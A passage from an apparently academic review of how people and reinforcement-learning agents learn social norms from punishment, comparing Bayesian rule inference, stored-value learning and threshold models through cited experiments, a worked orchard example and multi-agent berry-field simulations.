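This argument works better for praise than for punishment. Under the value-update rule, a praised action that no longer brings praise loses half its learned value after about seven repetitions at a learning rate of 0.1. But a newcomer who has stopped stealing has no experience that would correct the habit, so continued obedience after the punisher has left is consistent with both accounts.

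Ho and MacGlashan's account also requires more of the learner, who has to work out what the teacher wants and why. Ho and colleagues use this added demand to explain why nonhuman animals, though good at learning from rewards, seldom use rewards and punishments to teach one another.

### Fair punishers and hostile ones

A keeper may shout because the newcomer broke a rule or because he dislikes the newcomer. The table gives invented figures for three keepers who see someone pick next door. The rule again starts with a probability of 0.2.

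| Keeper | Shouts if there is a rule | Shouts if there is no rule | Probability of the rule after a shout | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Hostile to the picker | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Friend of the picker | 50% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Even if the shout is equally loud and unpleasant in all three cases, it changes the newcomer's belief a lot when it comes from the fair keeper and very little when it comes from the hostile one. A friend's shout is the most convincing, because friends rarely shout without a good reason.

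Usually the newcomer doesn't know whether the keeper who shouts is fair or hostile, and has to infer this along with the rule. If the keeper is equally likely to be either, one shout raises the probability of the rule from 0.2 to 0.40 and the probability that he is hostile from 0.5 to 0.77. Further shouts from the same keeper are weaker evidence for the rule than shouts from others, because his hostility can explain all of his shouts. Three shouts from him raise the probability of the rule to 0.59, while one shout from each of three keepers with independent attitudes raises it to 0.82.

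Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, modelled how onlookers infer a punisher's motives. In the model, a punisher weighs the consequences for themselves, the target and society, and onlookers infer those weights from what the punisher does. Punishers who care about their reputation anticipate these inferences. The model reproduces another researcher's finding that people were less willing to punish an unfair stranger when offered a small payment for doing so, apparently because accepting it would make them look selfish. Radkani and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand to show that it could produce such patterns, so the match isn't a precise test.

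Concern for reputation could even help the newcomer. A keeper who scolds a thief to impress the other keepers reveals what he thinks they disapprove of, and this belief is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

The later model in Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), *What people learn from punishment*, adds the wrongness of the act. An authority chooses between punishments according to

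utility = w₁ × (harm to the target) + w₂ × (fit between punishment and wrong) + w₃ × (gain or cost to the authority)

Harm counts as a negative number, so w₁ is negative for an authority who wants to hurt the target and positive for one who wants to protect them. The second weight is the authority's concern for justice, and the third is selfishness. The fit is best when the punishment is neither too harsh nor too lenient for the act. The authority usually picks the option with the highest utility, following the softmax rule, and the observer reasons backwards:

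P(wrongness, motives | punishment) ∝ P(punishment | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

Because a single equation covers wrongness and motives, what an observer learns about one depends on what they already believe about the other.

To test this, Radkani and colleagues invented societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". American adults rated the act and the authority on seven-point scales before and after learning what the authority did. The first study had 358 participants. When they had read that the authority cared about justice but knew nothing about the act, punishment made the act seem 1.28 points more wrong than inaction did, and harsh punishment made it seem 0.61 points more wrong than mild punishment did.

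The effect of punishment was 0.59 points smaller when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Radkani and colleagues describe this as a failure to communicate wrongness, but subtracting 0.59 from the full effect leaves about half of it, so people still seem to learn something when such an authority punishes.

In the second study, with 535 participants, people learned more about the act when an ally of the target punished it or a competitor did not. As in the orchard table, they learned most from the responses they least expected. A third study varied whether the authority lost or gained something by punishing.

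In the first study, Radkani and colleagues tested the model on scenarios they had not used to fit it. Its predictions of how beliefs about wrongness would change correlated at 0.93 with the actual changes. It was much worse at predicting changes in beliefs about selfishness (0.32), but the authority neither gained nor lost anything by punishing in that study, so there was little change to predict. With settings fitted only to the first study, the correlations for the second and third studies combined were 0.87 for wrongness and 0.65 for selfishness.

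These results are hard to explain if people learn from punishment only by storing how bad it was, because Tudo loses the same number of jats whether or not Paji is just. However, participants read stories and reported their beliefs, and nobody punished them or observed their later behavior. Radkani and colleagues also leave open whether children, or adults in other societies, would draw the same conclusions.

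Joint inference can increase disagreement between reasonable people. In the orchard example, two onlookers might both start out thinking that the keeper is equally likely to be fair or hostile. If one already gives the rule a probability of 0.9, a shout leaves that onlooker's view of the keeper about the same. If the other gives the rule a probability of 0.02, the same shout makes that onlooker 90% sure that the keeper is hostile, and still doubtful of the rule. In a fourth study, participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing on four days in a row. At the end, those who had initially thought daxing harmful and those who had thought it harmless were still 2.0 points apart on how wrong it was, and they had also come to differ by 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. But people who began with no view of daxing and trusted the authority came to agree with those who already thought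 it wrong.

MIT's *Learning from punishment* quotes Radkani describing this as a vicious cycle, in which suspicion of an authority affects how people interpret its next punishment. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the 2022 model to authorities who choose punishments with such an audience in mind. Punishment therefore teaches the rule best to people who don't yet have an opinion and who trust the punisher, as is often the case with newcomers.

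### Harsh, harmless and unclear punishments

If punishment works as a message, it shouldn't have to hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments that carry a message to be as effective as harmful ones. They also expect punishment to teach more when its intent is easy to infer. According to *Punishment*, a conference version of this work, people in some situations prefer a punishment that leaves the target no worse off. For example, a keeper might communicate the rule by coughing pointedly when the newcomer reaches for an apple.

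These findings concern what people expect to work. A more convincing test would punish real newcomers harmlessly and measure how quickly they learned. Even a harmless punishment, such as a cough, could work by warning of worse to come, so its success would count against the incentive view only if it carried no threat.

Severity carries information, as the gap between harsh and mild punishment in the Paji scenarios shows. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite earlier evidence that acts seem more serious when punishment is more likely or more severe, and suggest that people look for such cues especially when they are unsure whether an act deserves punishment. But a model-free learner also learns more from a harsher punishment, because the prediction error is larger. To separate the accounts, researchers have to keep severity fixed and change what the punishment means, for example by changing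 who imposes it.

People can also learn less about a rule from a harsher punishment. Participants who already thought an act was harmless took punishment of it as a sign that the authority was biased. An orchard keeper who banished someone for taking one piece of fallen fruit might frighten everyone there but convince onlookers mainly that he was a tyrant.

A punishment's message may be more about the offender than the offence. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon distinguish punishments meant to harm the recipient from punishments directed at the action, and test whether the two kinds send different messages. The keepers draw attention to the apple when they demand it back, but if they refuse to speak to the newcomer for a week, that could just mean they don't like the newcomer.

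### Evidence of a rule and a reason to obey it

Punishment can change behaviour without teaching anybody a rule. Most people who slow down near a speed camera already know the limit. To keep the two effects apart, write the value of picking next door as

value = apple − (chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction) − (probability of the rule × dislike of breaking it)

The following example adds the risk of a sanction to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's distinction between belief in a norm and the motive to follow it. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 to an experienced picker and a scolding is worth −1. He is 99% sure that a rule forbids picking, but he hardly minds breaking it (−0.2). With a 20% chance of a scolding, picking is worth 0.10, so he picks. If the keepers start watching more closely and the chance rises to 40%, picking is worth −0.10 and he stops. His belief about the rule hasn't changed,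 and he will start again when they watch less closely.

A newcomer who strongly dislikes breaking rules (1) but thinks the probability that this rule exists is only 0.2 values picking apples at 0.30 when nobody is around. One cough from a fair keeper raises the probability to 0.8 and lowers the value to −0.30. The newcomer now leaves the apples alone even in an empty orchard, although the cough did no harm and nobody is threatening another.

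By contrast, a hostile keeper's shouting gives the newcomer a good reason to keep away while he is around, but little reason to believe in a rule. So when someone stops doing something after a punishment, the change alone doesn't show which effect caused it. One could remove the threat and see whether the behaviour returns, but a model-free learner who never tries again would stay away, like someone who believes in the rule. It would be better to ask whether people now object when somebody else does it, or avoid the same act in a place where nobody has punished them.

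A learner who treats sanctions as evidence can still infer the wrong rule. Suppose a newcomer leaves the path, treads on some seedlings and picks an apple, and a keeper shouts. The shout is about equally likely whether the rule concerns the path, the seedlings or the apple, so it barely changes their relative probabilities. If the rule is against picking apples, a newcomer who thinks trampling is the most likely offence will avoid the seedlings next time but take another apple. The keeper could prevent this by pointing at the apple, but that wouldn't help a learner who attends only to how unpleasant the shouting was.

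Some people fail to learn which of their actions leads to punishment, even when the punishment follows a fixed pattern. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* describes a task in which one of two responses led to a signal and then to an attack. People who failed to avoid the attacks had learned that the signal came before them, but not which response produced the signal. A person can therefore know that punishment is coming without knowing which action caused it, and someone in that position can't infer the rule. The task involved no social norm, however, and when a norm is broken, the person punishing can at least explain what they are angry about.

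## Tests of the rival models on the same human choices

When a newcomer stops picking next door, they may have inferred a rule or may only have learned that picking there is unpleasant. The final behaviour is the same in both cases, but the choices leading up to it may differ. Researchers can therefore write each account as a computer model and test which one better predicts each decision made by the same people.

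### How to compare models of learning

A learning model has adjustable settings, such as the learning rate. Given these settings and what a person has experienced so far, the model assigns a probability to each option on the next trial. Researchers look for the settings that make the person's whole sequence of choices most probable. That highest probability, L, measures how well the model fits the choices.

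A model with more settings can nearly always fit better, even if the extra settings only capture accidents. Researchers therefore penalise flexibility, often with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of settings, and a lower AIC is better. Suppose a newcomer walks past a neighbour's tree 100 times and sometimes picks an apple. For simplicity, each of three invented models gives the same probability to every choice the newcomer made.

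| Model | Settings | Probability given to each actual choice | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.75 | 61.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 52.6 |
| C | 7 | 0.81 | 56.1 |

Model C fits best, but B wins because C's three extra settings improve the fit too little.

The model that scores best may still be poor, since its rivals may all be worse. Researchers can also simulate choices from the fitted model and compare them with people's choices. If real newcomers stop stealing suddenly but simulated ones stop gradually, the model fails to capture part of how people learn, regardless of its AIC.

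### Learning to turn down an unfair advantage

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, also compared models based on stored values with models based on inference. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a receiver accepts or rejects the split. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject splits that give them too little but seldom reject ones that give them too much.

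Each of the two experiments recruited 200 Americans online. Participants first acted as receivers and accepted or rejected five types of split, from 90:10 (90 cents for the proposer and 10 for them) to 10:90. They then made the same kind of decision on behalf of another receiver, the Teacher, and learned after each one what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher mostly rejected only the splits that left the Teacher worse off than the proposer, while the other also rejected splits that favoured the Teacher. Finally, participants went back to deciding for themselves.

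In the first experiment, participants who had made decisions for the second Teacher became more willing than the others to reject unfair splits that favored them. Their rejection rate rose by about 10 percentage points more for 30:70 splits and 15 points more for 10:90 splits. They also came to see these splits as less fair.

Zhang and colleagues fitted seven models to the decisions that participants made for the Teacher:

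| Model | What the learner stores | What feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosing | A fixed chance of rejecting each type of split | Nothing |
| Static preference | Fixed levels of "envy" and "guilt" | Nothing |
| Basic reinforcement learning | A value for accepting and for rejecting each type of split | Those values, at one learning rate |
| Offer-sensitive reinforcement learning | The same | Those values, at a different rate for each type of split |
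| The basic model with fitted starting values | The same, but each person may start with different values | Those values, at one learning rate |
| Similarity reinforcement learning | Values for every possible split | The values for that split and for similar ones |
| Preference inference | An estimate of the Teacher's envy and guilt | The estimate |

Envy and guilt come from an economic theory by Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike getting less than others and may also dislike getting more. For a receiver who gets the larger share,

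value of accepting = own share − guilt × (own share − proposer's share)

The Teacher rejects a split if this value is negative. With a 30:70 split, accepting is worth 70 − 40 × guilt, so a Teacher who rejects it must have a guilt level above 1.75. Any level above 1.125 is enough to reject a 10:90 split. A learner who knows that the Teacher rejects 30:70 can infer that the Teacher would also reject 10:90, without having seen the Teacher respond to it. A learner who stores a separate value for each type of split can't infer anything about 10:90.

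The preference-inference model had the lowest AIC. Its simulated learners also followed the participants' learning curves closely, including the difference between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues created 200 artificial participants with known parameter values and found that their fitting method could recover those values. This makes the estimates more trustworthy, but it doesn't test whether the method would pick the right model out of the seven.

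In the second experiment, participants received no feedback on the most extreme splits. Those with the second Teacher still became more likely to reject 10:90 splits when choosing for the Teacher, and afterwards when choosing for themselves. Their own rejection rate rose about 12 percentage points more than the other group's. The preference-inference model again fitted best.

This is good evidence that people stored something more general than a list of values for particular splits. The evidence for inference over reinforcement is less decisive than the ranking suggests. The static-preference model, which doesn't learn at all, beat all three simple reinforcement models. They must have lost partly because they don't represent fairness, so a 90:10 split is no more related to a 70:30 split than to a 50:50 one. Preference inference also beat the similarity model, which was a stronger competitor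 because it could generalise between splits and its starting values depended on how unequal each split was.

The winning model isn't fully Bayesian either. It keeps a single estimate of guilt rather than assigning probabilities to different levels. It calculates what limit the Teacher's latest response places on that estimate, then moves the estimate towards the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe this only as conceptually consistent with Bayesian updating. In the orchard example, such a learner would store something like a rule but revise it in small steps, much as the model-free learner revises V.

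The journal's editors and reviewers judged the evidence incomplete, mainly because the participants might not have learned egalitarianism from the Teacher. Zhang and colleagues concede that the group with the first Teacher may have been learning not to reject favourable splits, which would widen the gap between the groups. An indifferent Teacher, or none, would have provided a cleaner baseline. The participants also learned one person's preferences, so the study doesn't show how a newcomer would learn what the keepers expect as a group.

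### Rules learned from being told "correct"

Two experiments in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) also tested whether people apply what they have learned to new cases. In the scenario, kidnappers held two groups of hostages, and the participant could save only one group. The screen showed each group as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. In the first experiment, with 130 participants, both groups always contained the same number of people, but one die had more spots and the other had more people in each spot.

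Some participants heard that they were "correct" when they saved the group on the die with fewer spots, and others when they saved the group on the die with more. A third set got no feedback. After 30 trials, those learning the fewer-spots rule had followed it 94% of the time on average. Participants who had learned either rule kept to it in 20 further trials with new pairs of dice and no feedback.

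A learner who had stored a value for each picture would have had to guess when the pictures changed. But one who had stored a value for the feature "fewer spots" would have kept choosing as these participants did, so the result doesn't show whether they learned a rule or a value for a well-chosen feature. Participants were also told whether each answer was right, which is much easier to interpret than a keeper's shout.

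The second experiment, with 240 people, used the same training but then made one group of hostages larger than the other. Most people saved the larger group, even when that broke the rule they had learned. But the rule still had some influence. When the larger group was on the die with fewer spots, people without feedback saved it 89% of the time, while those who had learned to favour more spots saved it only 66% of the time. The rule might have been harder to set aside after several weeks of practice than after 30 trials, and people have little reason to follow a rule about dice when breaking it would save more lives.

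### Faster learning about actions than omissions

Hertz (2021), in *Learning how to behave*, studied how people adapt to the behaviour of a whole group. Participants played a multiplayer game with bots that followed different norms. At first, participants complied with each norm. After gaining experience with one norm, they adapted to a new one unless the first was a norm of actively harming others, which was hard to replace.

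Hertz used computational models of learning, in the tradition of reinforcement learning, to explain these patterns. In this analysis, participants learned faster about active behaviour than about omissions, and they attributed harmful behaviour more readily than beneficial behaviour to all members of the group.

Faster learning about actions is consistent with Cushman's suggestion that stored values attach mostly to actions and not to failures to act, but a Bayesian learner could show the same difference. Suppose that people perform some action 10% of the time without a norm, 80% of the time under a norm in favour of it, and 2% of the time under a norm against it. Seeing somebody do it favours the first norm over no norm by 8 to 1, while seeing somebody not do it favours the second norm over no norm by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. About 24 such omissions would provide as much evidence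 as one action. A faster learning rate for actions may therefore describe people's behaviour without explaining it. To find out, an experiment would have to make the two kinds of evidence equally informative.

### Tracking frequencies or updating beliefs

A simpler alternative to Bayesian inference is to infer a norm by counting how many people do something. Duan, Guo and colleagues (*A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, 2026) compared the two using animations of five cartoon characters. They varied how many characters moved in a straight line and asked participants how likely it was that the group had a norm of doing so.

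The first two experiments each had 32 participants. Before any character moved, participants' average judgment of how likely a norm was stood close to 0.5. In the first experiment, it rose with each additional character that conformed. In the second, which added characters that visibly deviated, participants thought a norm unlikely when a quarter of the characters they saw conformed, were undecided at a half, and thought it likely at three quarters or more. Duan and colleagues concluded from a third experiment that people can infer a norm without first inferring what the group's members want. This conclusion differs from the model Tan and Ong favoured, in which norms act partly through desires.

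Both the Bayesian model and the frequency-tracking model predicted the judgments in the first experiment, with slopes of 0.69 and 0.48. Duan and colleagues then ran a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between the experimental conditions. In that analysis, the Bayesian slope was 0.49 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.99) and the frequency-tracking slope was 0.40 (95% interval −3.31 to 4.80).

Duan and colleagues take this as support for the Bayesian model, but the Bayesian model's own interval just includes zero. The test is also poorly suited to frequency tracking, which makes only a few distinct predictions, depending on how many characters conformed. An analysis that already controls for the conditions therefore leaves it almost nothing to explain. The judgments fit Bayesian updating but do not rule out frequency tracking.

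### Sampling until a threshold, then committing

A threshold model may do better than either Bayesian rule induction or model-free learning. *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions* (Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang, 2026) proposes that people learn conventions in two stages. At first they choose among the options at random, favouring those they have met more often. Once one option is common enough, they commit to it.

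The threshold comes from linguistics. Children learning English have to discover that "add -ed" is a general rule for the past tense even though "ran" and "swam" are exceptions. According to Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, a rule that could apply to N items becomes general for the learner only if the number of exceptions, e, is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

| Items (N) | Exceptions tolerated | Share that must follow the rule |
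|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 70% |
| 100 | 21 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 86% |

Yang derives the formula from the time it takes to find a word's form in memory. A speaker who has no rule searches a list of all 100 verbs, starting with the most common. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the search takes about 19 steps on average. A speaker with a rule first checks the list of exceptions and then applies the rule to everything else. With 10 exceptions this takes about 9 steps, so the rule saves time. With 30 it takes about 23, so the speaker would do better to memorise every verb. The formula gives the approximate number of exceptions at which the two methods take equally long.

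In the orchard example, a newcomer who has watched 10 keepers pass a neighbour's tree would adopt the rule if no more than four of them took an apple. The newcomer can do this without computing the rule's probability or being scolded.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested the idea on people with a name-matching task. Each player sees a stranger's face and types a name for it, and the computer pairs them with another player. Both earn money if their names match and lose some if they don't. Any name will do as long as the others use it too, so a shared name is a convention in the strict sense.

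Levitt (2026), in *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy*, reports that groups of 24, 48 and 96 players all agreed on a name within 20 to 30 rounds. Guilbeault and colleagues then tested how well different models could predict each player's next choice. In the imitation model, a player copies their last partner. In the optimising model, a player chooses the name that has come up most often. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the threshold model was right nearly nine times out of ten, the imitation model about eight, and the optimising model roughly six.

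The optimiser's low score is puzzling, because if people follow the threshold theory exactly and both models use the same memory, the optimiser should make at least as many correct predictions as the threshold model. Above the threshold, both models predict the same name. Below it, the theory holds that players choose names in proportion to how often they remember them. Suppose a player remembers 12 rounds, in which one name came up five times, another four times and a third three times. Predicting the most common name will be right 42% of the time, while drawing a name at random in the same proportions will be right only 35% of the time. The large gap between the models' scores must therefore depend on how the study defined the optimiser's memory or scored the rounds before players committed. The probability each model gave to the actual choices would be a fairer measure than the number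 of correct predictions.

Other evidence for the threshold doesn't depend on this score. In some groups, a minority of planted players insisted on a new name after the others had settled on one, and the new name took over once the planted players reached about 25% of the group. *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials* (Centola, 2018) describes ten such trials, five with fewer than 25% planted players and five with more, in which the other participants couldn't tell who was planted. A threshold could produce this tipping point. Players with a memory of 12 rounds tolerate four exceptions. If 10% of partners are planted, only about 0.4% of the players committed to the old name will have met five or more exceptions in the last 12 rounds. If 25% are, about 16% will have. Those players go back to sampling, which exposes the rest to more exceptions, and the old convention can break down.

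The team also ran a preregistered second game, in which participants predicted, under controlled amounts of noise, whether another player would choose red or blue. The threshold model again best reproduced how fast people learned.

It is less clear why the formula should work for names. Yang stresses that it applies to the number of different words, however often each occurs, but players seem to have counted encounters. The derivation also assumes a search through a list of words with very unequal frequencies, and nothing in the game obviously corresponds to that list. Perhaps any threshold of around two thirds would have predicted the choices about as well.

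### Whether the threshold rules out Bayesian learning

The threshold model also outperformed "a variety of optimization approaches, including Bayesian inference", according to the abstract accompanying the study's public code, *name-game*. How much this matters for rule induction depends on what the Bayesian model was inferring.

One natural Bayesian learner estimates how common each name is and picks the one most likely to match. With equal priors, that is always the name that has come up most often, so the learner behaves exactly like the optimiser. If this model predicts people's choices poorly, their beliefs could still be Bayesian, and the fault may lie in the assumption that they always pick the best option. A learner with the same beliefs who sampled names according to their probabilities would behave much like a player in the first stage.

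Another Bayesian learner would ask whether the group has a convention at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of players use the leading name if it is a convention and 40% if it isn't, and that the learner starts with both at 0.5. After 12 encounters, the probability of a convention is as follows:

| Encounters with the leading name | Probability of a convention |
|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.04 |
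| 8 of 12 | 0.34 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.87 |
| 10 of 12 | 0.99 |

A sudden change in behaviour is evidence against imitation and simple optimising, but not against gradual updating of probabilities. A learner who updates gradually, but samples while doubtful and commits when confident, will be hard to distinguish from someone using the Tolerance Principle, which requires 8 of 12 cases to fit the rule. The sudden change also suits the view that people learn conventions as rules, with exceptions they can disregard.

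The threshold theory does have one clear advantage here, because its formula has no adjustable settings, whereas the figures of 90% and 40% were picked to make the jump fall in the right place.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Bayesian models of the mind often follow an approach that the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, researchers identify the problem the mind has to solve, derive the best solution, and use it to explain what people do. Critics, including Jones and Love, and Bowers and Davis, have long objected that researchers are free to choose the problem, the hypotheses and the priors after seeing the results, so that almost any behaviour turns out to be optimal for some problem.

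They are right about a single judgment, because a suitable prior will produce any posterior strictly between 0 and 1. The earlier case of the children who protested after seeing one example shows this.

Defenders reply that the freedom to choose a prior shrinks quickly when the same prior has to account for several judgments. Suppose people give a rule a probability of 0.05 before seeing anything, 0.30 after one keeper's restraint and 0.36 after ten equally informative cases. The first step requires each act of restraint to multiply the odds by about 8, and at that rate the probability would exceed 0.99 after five, so no prior fits all three judgments. Similarly, no single prior fitted the adults' answers in the scope experiments with the islanders. Researchers can also measure the priors separately, as Tan and Ong did, or fit a model to some scenarios and test it on others, as Radkani and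 colleagues did.

The reply is convincing for those experiments, but it leaves much of the complaint unanswered. Researchers can always respond to a failed prediction by changing the hypothesis space or making the likelihood more elaborate. AIC doesn't penalize this flexibility, because it counts only the parameters fitted to the data. Defenders of Bayesian models usually answer that each particular model is meant to be falsifiable, but the general framework is not. If so, a model's success supports only its own assumptions, not the claim that people are Bayesian in general.

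Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because researchers decide which features of a situation get their own value. One of the ultimatum game models had seven parameters per person. The Tolerance Principle is stricter, but researchers still have to decide what counts as an item or an exception. Yang says that the principle "lives and dies by the number", and in a social setting the number depends on how many encounters people remember.

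### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compares all the main models on how people learn a social norm. Zhang and colleagues compared an inference model with a stored-value model, but participants were learning one Teacher's preferences. Duan and colleagues asked for judgments about a group, but they compared updating with counting. In the name game, neither the imitator nor the optimiser was the model-free learner described earlier, which adjusts the value of each name after winning or losing money.

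A fair test would fit three models to the same choices. One would be a model-free learner given useful features, such as whose plot a tree stands on. Another would update the probabilities of explicit rules, and the third would commit to a rule at a threshold. Participants would need to see both people refraining from theft and people being scolded for it, in varying proportions. They would also need to be free to steal, so that researchers could count how many times each person stole before stopping. The researchers could then move participants to an unfamiliar plot and see who still refrained from stealing.

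Some sequences of evidence would distinguish the models especially well. Suppose a participant sees six of ten keepers leave a neighbour's apples alone, then sees six of another ten do the same, and nobody is scolded. With the prior of 0.05 and the softmax figures used earlier, a Bayesian learner's probability of a rule rises from 0.32 after the first ten keepers to 0.81 after all twenty. A learner who follows the Tolerance Principle and remembers everyone adopts the rule after the first ten, because it tolerates four exceptions in ten, but drops it after twenty, because it doesn't tolerate eight. A learner who adjusts values only after being scolded doesn't change them and keeps picking apples.

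## Artificial agents that acquire norms by reinforcement

Researchers who fit models to people's choices have to infer how people learn, but in a simulation they know because they built the learners. If simulated agents that can't plan or weigh hypotheses come to share a norm, stored values must be enough to produce one. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities published three simulations of this kind between 2020 and 2022.

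Each simulation is a Markov game, a model in which several agents act over many steps, changing a shared state and receiving individual rewards. Each agent sees a small coloured picture of its surroundings and chooses simple actions such as turning left or stepping forward. An agent can't store a value for every possible picture because there are far too many, so it has a neural network that estimates the value of what is in view and selects the next action. A training program adjusts the network after each prediction error, much as the newcomer's V changed after each scolding, but the network can also generalise from one picture to similar ones.

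### A field of one colour

Köster and colleagues put 24 agents in a field of 685 berry plants, divided equally among five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can also recolour unripe plants. Berries ripen much faster when many plants share their colour, so the agents get the most berries when the whole field is one colour. But each agent gains most if that colour is its favourite, and their favourites differ.

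Recolouring plants takes time that an agent could spend eating, which causes two problems. Early on, a few agents who recolour plants red achieve little while others turn the same plants green (the start-up problem). Once one colour is common, each agent does better to eat and leave the recolouring to others, since all 24 agents benefit from a recoloured plant but only one spends time on it (the free-rider problem). Köster and colleagues separated the two problems by varying the starting field and the agents' tastes.

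| Field at the start | Agents' tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | All the same | Highest rewards |
| One colour | Four groups with different favourites | Highest rewards, as agents quickly learned to leave the field alone |
| Five colours | All the same | Lower rewards, because of free-riding |
| Five colours | Four groups with different favourites | Lowest rewards, because of both problems |

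Agents kept a yellow field yellow even when all of them preferred red. An agent that recolours some yellow plants gets a few red berries that rarely ripen, and slightly slows the ripening of the yellow ones.

When the field started with five colours, agents stopped finding it worthwhile to plant once about 58% of the plants shared a colour, whether or not it was their favourite. If the chance of ripening rises with the cube of the number of plants of the same colour, as it roughly does in the game, each plant of the dominant colour ripens only a fifth as fast at 58% as in a field of one colour (0.58³ is about 0.20).

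In a longer run, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. Each group planted its own favourite at first. Later the agents who liked blue switched to planting red, followed by those who liked yellow. Köster and colleagues measure the strength of a convention by how far the field differs from the mixture that would result if every agent planted its favourite. In this run, that mixture would be about 46% red (11 out of 24).

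Which colour wins can depend on something trivial. With four groups of equal size, agents settled on whichever colour the researchers had made brightest.

The agents learned the convention mainly from berry rewards rather than from sanctions. They could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 200 steps, but they settled on one colour more fully when the researchers disabled the beam.

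The agents also behaved habitually. In one version, each episode's 24 players came at random from 12 networks with different colour preferences, so the most popular colour varied between episodes. Agents that could assess the group and plan accordingly would have changed colours each time, but these agents didn't learn to.

A standard run lasted 10 million steps. Comparisons of how much experience the two kinds of learner need are based on numbers like this, but these agents also had to learn what a berry was and how to reach one.

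### Learning what the group punishes

Planting red in that field is a convention but hardly a social norm, because no agent has any view about what others should plant. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021; journal version 2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built agents that come closer to having such a view.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, one agent can zap another within range. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping an agent within range counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of every instance of approval and disapproval across the group, including what the potential punisher saw just beforehand. The researchers compare this record to gossip, or to a shared database of drivers honking at one another.

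Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a second neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent in it. Let c be the scene, p(c) the classifier's estimate, and z the outcome, which is 1 for a zap and 0 for no zap. Over M occasions, training minimises

loss = −(1/M) × sum of [z ln p(c) + (1 − z) ln(1 − p(c))]

When the classifier gives a zap a probability of 0.9, the loss for that occasion is 0.11 if the zap happens and 2.30 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

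The classifier then affects behaviour through an internal reward, which the agent receives on top of its reward for eating.

| What the agent does | Classifier's estimate for the target | Internal reward in the berry game | In the cleaning game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaps | 0.5 or more | +0.2 | +1 |
| Zaps | Below 0.5 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Doesn't zap | Any | 0 | 0 |

Everything else is model-free. Agents get into the habit of punishing what the group punishes because doing so gives them an internal reward, and of avoiding those acts because being zapped reduces their reward. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for a while.

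The agents are therefore hybrids. They choose actions using learned values, but the classifier stores something closer to a rule, because it applies to any agent in view and is separate from the learning agent's own rewards. Their success would therefore be stronger evidence for learning from sanctions than for learning without any representation of what the group disapproves of.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. The first was a version of the berry game with 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents preferred red, half preferred green and none preferred blue. In the second, agents ate apples, which grew only if the group concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games an agent took on the colour of its latest work and usually turned grey if it only ate, so others could recognise free-riders on sight.

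Groups with the classifier did better in both games than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. In the berry game, the dominant colour covered more than half of the field on average across 20 runs. Total zapping didn't fall in either game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped. Agents without a classifier also zapped one another, for instance to get at a berry first. In groups with the classifier, agents were zapped more for departing from the dominant colour, as one would expect of a norm.

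### Why a group can settle on a colour nobody prefers

Some groups with the classifier filled their field with blue. If agents happen to plant slightly more blue early in training and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved. The internal reward then makes the agents more often punish those who plant other colors, which makes the classifiers more confident.

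The training procedure may explain why such a small difference is enough. Occasions with a zap are rare, so the procedure gives them as much total weight as occasions without one. Suppose agents meet grey and coloured agents equally often, and zap grey ones 6% of the time and coloured ones 2% of the time. With this weighting, an ideal classifier would give grey agents a score of 0.61 and coloured agents 0.33. It would classify being grey as something the group disapproves of, although 94% of encounters with grey agents involve no zap.

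By getting agents to agree on blue, the norm leaves them better off than they would be in a mixed field, although red or green would be better still. In this version of the game, the chance of ripening rises in proportion to the number of plants of the same colour, so a field split equally among three colours produces a third as many berries as a field of one colour. A berry from the mixed field is worth 1.33 on average to an agent that eats berries of any colour. If average earnings in a blue field are 1, they are about 0.44 in a mixed field and 1.5 in a red or green one, ignoring the time spent planting.

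Norms learned this way can also be unfair. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms, and *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is about unequal norms.

### When obedience removes the evidence

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, although their appendix gives 100 million for the berry game. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the cleaning game, the groups' earnings rose sharply early in training and then fell quickly.

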